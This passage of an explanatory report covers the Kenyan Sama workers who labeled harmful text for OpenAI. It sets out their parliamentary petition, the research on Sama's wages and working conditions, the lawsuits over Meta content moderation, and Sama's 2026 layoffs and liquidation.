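Mathenge told Kantrowitz that he and the other workers were "very proud" of what they had done. Okinyi said that he felt good seeing people around the world use ChatGPT, but that making it safe had destroyed his family and his mental health. He told the Journal he kept asking himself whether his contribution had been worth what he received in return.

By July 2023, Okinyi and Mulinya were doing data work at other companies, on projects without toxic content, while Kairu was unemployed. They demanded better pay and protection, and Okinyi said he wanted better conditions for everyone who does such work now or in the future.

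### What happened to the petition

The four petitioners asked the National Assembly, the lower house of Kenya's parliament, to investigate Sama and similar companies, and to examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected young Kenyans working for foreign technology firms. They wanted a law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work, and they wanted companies that contributed to exploitation to lose their licenses. They also proposed amending the Employment Act to protect outsourced workers, and occupational health law to recognize exposure to harmful content as a hazard of the job. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, and the British nonprofit Foxglove supported them.

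They also complained that when the OpenAI contract ended, Sama let them go without paying everything it owed. The Journal gives a different account of their departure, reporting that Kairu, Okinyi and Mulinya moved to other projects at Sama and left at the end of 2022.

The petition seems never to have come before the full Assembly. The March edition of the National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 102 petitions presented since November 2022, and none concerns OpenAI, Sama or content moderators. The August 2026 edition also lists no such petition for July to November 2023. The clerks may still have received it. More than twenty numbers are missing from the 2023 sequence, and although the tracker does not explain the gaps, they suggest that some petitions got a number but never reached the House.

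Other petitions about technology got further. A petition to ban TikTok reached the House on 15 August 2023, five weeks after the labelers filed theirs. A committee reported on it in September 2024, and the House adopted the report in February 2026. Motorcycle riders who work through ride-hailing and delivery apps petitioned for legal recognition and protection in September 2024, and the House adopted a committee report on their petition less than seven months later.

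Musa Nyandusi, the labour ministry's secretary for occupational safety and health, showed some sympathy for the labelers' proposal on occupational health. He told Wangari in 2024 that the government had recognized loopholes in its policy and that workplaces faced new challenges, but he announced no specific change.

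## What independent studies found at Sama, and what became of the company

Two research teams have studied Sama's workforce. Economists ran a randomized trial that ended in 2020, and Fairwork assessed the company in 2023 and 2025. Neither examined the OpenAI project, but their findings help show whether Sama's jobs were better than the alternatives in Nairobi and whether they paid enough to live on.

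### A randomized trial of Sama's jobs

In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (2021), Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's free ten-day course in digital skills. They randomly assigned 286 applicants to the course alone, 548 to the course plus a referral for a job at Sama, and 281 to neither. Because the assignment was random, later differences in earnings between the groups probably came from the course and the referral, not from differences in ability or ambition.

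Sama was a partner in the trial, and its staffing needs affected the design. For three months, every new trainee went into the referral group because Sama needed extra workers for a large client. The first surveys began in April 2017, according to *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials. The table gives results from the last survey, about two and a half years after people joined. The figures for the two treated groups are the comparison group's average plus the estimated effect.

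| | Neither | Course only | Course and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings (shillings) | 13,440 | 15,474 | 18,413 |
| Unemployed | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | 28.0 | 33.4 |

The referral group earned 37% more than the comparison group. Only about half of its members ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably about twice as large, or roughly 10,000 shillings a month. Women gained more than men (60% against 26%). The course alone brought no reliable gain, and the small differences in the middle column could be due to chance.

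Longer hours account for much of the 37% rise in earnings. The referral group worked 22% more hours, so its earnings per hour rose by only about 12%. The extra hours were still a benefit to people who had struggled to find work. Among those surveyed before Kenya's Covid restrictions, hours rose less but earnings rose by a similar amount, so the hourly gain may have been larger in normal times.

Sama has also made a much bigger claim, that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) questioned that claim. The trial shows why such a figure means little without a comparison group. Average earnings among people who received neither the course nor the referral rose 3.6-fold, from 3,686 to 13,440 shillings a month, though almost none of them ever worked at Sama. Most applicants were unemployed when they applied,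 and many would have found work anyway.

The trial suggests the OpenAI agents also earned more than they could have elsewhere. With the explicit-content bonus, an agent made about 29,600 shillings a month. People in the comparison group who had jobs averaged about 19,200, assuming the unemployed earned nothing. The two figures are about two years apart, and the OpenAI agents may have had better prospects than the trial's applicants, but the gap is wide.

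The trial ended more than a year before OpenAI sent its first passages, and Atkin and colleagues described the work as tasks such as tagging images and classifying data, so the trial provides no evidence about harm from explicit text. The referral group rated their lives about half a point higher on a ten-point scale. That is a benefit of an ordinary office job, and it can't be applied to people who spent their shifts reading about child abuse.

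### Fairwork's two assessments

Fairwork judges a company against minimum standards, regardless of what its workers could earn elsewhere. It awards up to two points for each of five principles, and a company can get the second point only if it has the first. Fairwork withholds a point when it lacks evidence that a company meets the standard, so a low score does not prove a violation.

Sama invited Fairwork to assess it in early 2023. For *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*, Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023) conducted 46 interviews and visited two of Sama's offices in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda. They reached some workers through Sama and others without its knowledge. They initially found that Sama appeared to meet none of Fairwork's principles. Workers described unpaid overtime, contracts as short as one month, sexual harassment and a "culture of fear" in which complaining could cost them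 their jobs.

Fairwork gave Sama these findings in August 2023. Sama responded with 24 changes, including paid overtime, a limit on the working week and longer contracts. Fairwork then raised Sama's score to 5 out of 10.

The follow-up was harder to carry out because Sama, although it agreed to take part, refused access to its sites and did not approve a company-wide survey. Fairwork instead interviewed 32 workers it found through unions, researchers and social media, and also used desk research and evidence from management. It could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 earlier commitments, and in October 2025 it gave Sama a score of 3 out of 10.

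| Principle | 2023 | 2025 | Main reason for the 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | Above the minimum wage, but not a living wage |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | Better safety policies, but casual workers lacked leave and health insurance |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | Contracts matched project length, but none were permanent |
| Management | 0 | 0 | Workers still reported bullying and favoritism |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | Sama recognized no independent workers' body |

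In 2023 Fairwork gave points partly for promises, but in 2025 it counted only policies already in place and promises that had led to concrete improvements. The fall from five to three therefore does not mean that conditions got worse. Fairwork found that some conditions had improved, and it recorded 22 further changes or commitments.

The 2025 interviews may overstate discontent because workers' organizations helped recruit the participants. Those who helped included Mophat Okinyi, the former quality analyst on the OpenAI project, who had since founded an organization for technology workers. The 2023 interviews, which produced the more serious allegations, are less open to this objection because Sama itself arranged some of them.

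Both assessments took place after Sama had stopped moderating content and more than a year after the OpenAI project ended, so they cannot show what happened to the OpenAI labelers. But a few findings are relevant to the disputes about that project. Workers told Fairwork in 2025 that wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours, which would discourage attendance even if therapists were available. Sama then changed its overtime policy to count the sessions as working time.

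Sama's senior managers also told Cant and colleagues that they had not known how common one-month contracts were. If so, they were unaware of a basic fact about their workforce, which makes it more believable that they did not know how the OpenAI texts were affecting people. It also reflects badly on how they ran the company.

In 2022, after criticism of working conditions, Sama set up an "ethics guild" to review new projects before the company accepted them. The guild came too late to protect the OpenAI labelers, but it could set conditions for new work, and its reviews led Sama to turn some projects down.

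### The living wage

Sama had publicly promised to pay a living wage, which is meant to cover the basic needs of workers and their dependents. Cant and colleagues found that before September 2023 the company treated its own living-wage figure as a guideline, and that actual pay could be substantially lower. Sama then promised to raise every base salary to the recommended level. About 4,000 workers stood to gain up to 15%, which implies that the lowest-paid had been earning about 13% less than Sama's own figure.

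In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings a month (about $238). The company said it had used the Anker methodology, a standard way of estimating a living wage from the local cost of food, housing and other needs. But Fairwork found that Sama had left dependents out of its food costs, and food is usually the largest expense for a poor household. Fairwork concluded that the new minimum was still below independent estimates that include dependents, but it did not give any of those estimates, so the size of the shortfall is unclear.

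The OpenAI agents had a basic salary of 21,000 shillings. Sama did not hold itself to its own living-wage figure before September 2023, so that salary may well have been below a living wage too, though the bonus would have made up some or all of the difference. Settling the question would require an independent living-wage estimate for Nairobi in late 2021.

### The argument over exploitation

Defenders of Sama's pay compare it with what workers could earn elsewhere. Sama and its founder, Leila Janah, both judged it by local standards. In a July 2021 Forbes article, Christopher Marquis presented the trial as validation of Sama's ethical supply chain. IPA (2021), a nonprofit partner in the trial, shared the article on its website. Marquis wrote before the OpenAI project began, so he was defending Sama's ordinary work, not the labeling of explicit text.

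Critics focus more on the harm and on what recruits knew beforehand. Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer who supported the labelers' petition and also represents Facebook moderators, accused Facebook and Sama in DW's *Kenya* of luring "young, promising yet vulnerable, and unsuspecting youth". Others compare the pay with a living wage, as Fairwork does, or with the $12.50 contract rate, of which the agents took home about 11%.

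The facts behind these arguments can all be true because they concern different things. A job can pay more than the alternatives and still not cover a family's needs if the alternatives are very poor, as they were here. Nearly a third of the trial's comparison group had no work.

The earnings argument is weaker for the OpenAI project. The trial compared people who had a chance of a job at Sama with people who did not, but several of the OpenAI labelers already worked at Sama on harmless projects before it moved them to explicit text. Their alternative was to keep labeling pictures of roads for about $70 a month less. The trial therefore can't show whether an extra $70 a month was fair pay for them to read descriptions of rape and child abuse all day.

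Labelers objected when Sama canceled the project, which suggests that at least some of them thought the job was worth doing on those terms. This gives the company some support, but consent is a weak defense if people learned how the texts affected them only after they had started, and could not easily refuse to continue.

The contract rate also covered Sama's other costs, so it is a better guide to what higher pay would have cost than to how unfair the pay was. If OpenAI had paid $12.50 for every hour worked, doubling the lowest take-home pay would have added about 11% to its bill, before extra taxes. If Sama really received closer to $5.34 per hour worked, as the smaller contract total implies, the increase would have been about 25%. OpenAI could have afforded either increase because the contracts were so small.

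On this evidence, the comparison with other jobs is a good defense of Sama's ordinary labeling work but not of the OpenAI project. Higher pay would not have prevented the nightmares and panic attacks that workers described. Shorter exposure, a clear warning and competent therapists might have, but workers said these protections were missing or inadequate. Wage surveys can't settle whether the arrangement was exploitation, because that depends partly on whether an employer wrongs people by offering them a harmful job that still pays better than anything else they can get.

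### Facebook, the union and the courts

Criddle and Murgia (2023) reported in *Kenya*, a Financial Times article, that Sama's January 2023 decision to give up content moderation eliminated about 200 jobs and left several employees without work permits. The moderation work ended in March.

Daniel Motaung, the moderator whom Sama had fired in 2019, had already sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022, alleging human trafficking and union-busting. In 2023 almost 200 of the dismissed moderators sued for unfair dismissal. They also alleged forced labor and irregular pay, according to Africanews' *1100 Kenyan workers face lay off as Meta ends contract with Sama* (2026).

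Meta argued that Kenya's labor court had no power over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators. In April 2023 a judge ruled that the court could hear the dismissal case, according to *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions* by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that tracks such cases. Meta lost an appeal in September 2024, which allowed 185 moderators to take their case to trial.

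In May 2023, between the jurisdiction ruling and the labelers' petition to parliament, more than 150 workers formed what BHRRC describes as Africa's first content moderators' union. They had worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

Kenya's government was promoting outsourcing as a source of jobs for young people. A bill drafted in 2024 to amend the country's business laws could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labor and human rights violations, according to Fairwork. Thirty-five workers linked to the Africa Tech Workers movement challenged it in court in 2025, and Parliament was still considering it late that year. If it becomes law in that form, workers in the labelers' position would find it harder to hold their employer responsible, nearly the opposite of what the four petitioners had asked for.

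Claims over Facebook moderation have continued to grow. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that thirty former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million, from Meta and Sama's Kenyan company. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract Kenya amid legal turmoil privacy scandals* (2026) puts the total that moderators are seeking from the two companies at more than $1.6 billion.

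### Layoffs and liquidation

After Sama left moderation, it still depended on Meta, labeling data for Meta's AI systems until April 2026, when Meta gave notice that it was ending a large contract in Nairobi. Sama tried to keep the work and failed, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 people, roughly a third of the Kenyan workforce that Fairwork had counted the year before.

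Annepeace Alwala, who led Sama's operations in Kenya, described losing the Meta contract as routine. "Client programmes evolve," she said in a statement quoted in TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. HapaKenya reported speculation that Meta was retreating after an investigation by The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that campaigns for accountability in the technology industry, but the only evidence for this is the timing. In March, Kenya's data protection regulator had confirmed that it was investigating possible privacy violations involving Meta's Ray-Ban glasses.

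Seven months later, on 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had told creditors in a letter that it was winding up its operations and selling its assets. Sama blamed lawsuits. The loss of the Meta contract, which had provided work for a third of its Kenyan staff, likely contributed by leaving the company less money to defend itself in court.

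None of these events links the liquidation to TIME's 2023 report on OpenAI. Facebook moderators brought the large claims against Sama, while the OpenAI labelers had taken their complaint to parliament. The OpenAI contracts were also too small and ended too long before the closure for their loss to explain it.

The liquidation may make it harder for former workers to collect any compensation a court awards, because they could have to compete with Sama's other creditors. It also makes the question of Meta's own liability more important. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the Oversight Lab is now calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The Lab argues that the current system leaves workers pursuing a contractor, with no recourse against the company that benefited from their work.
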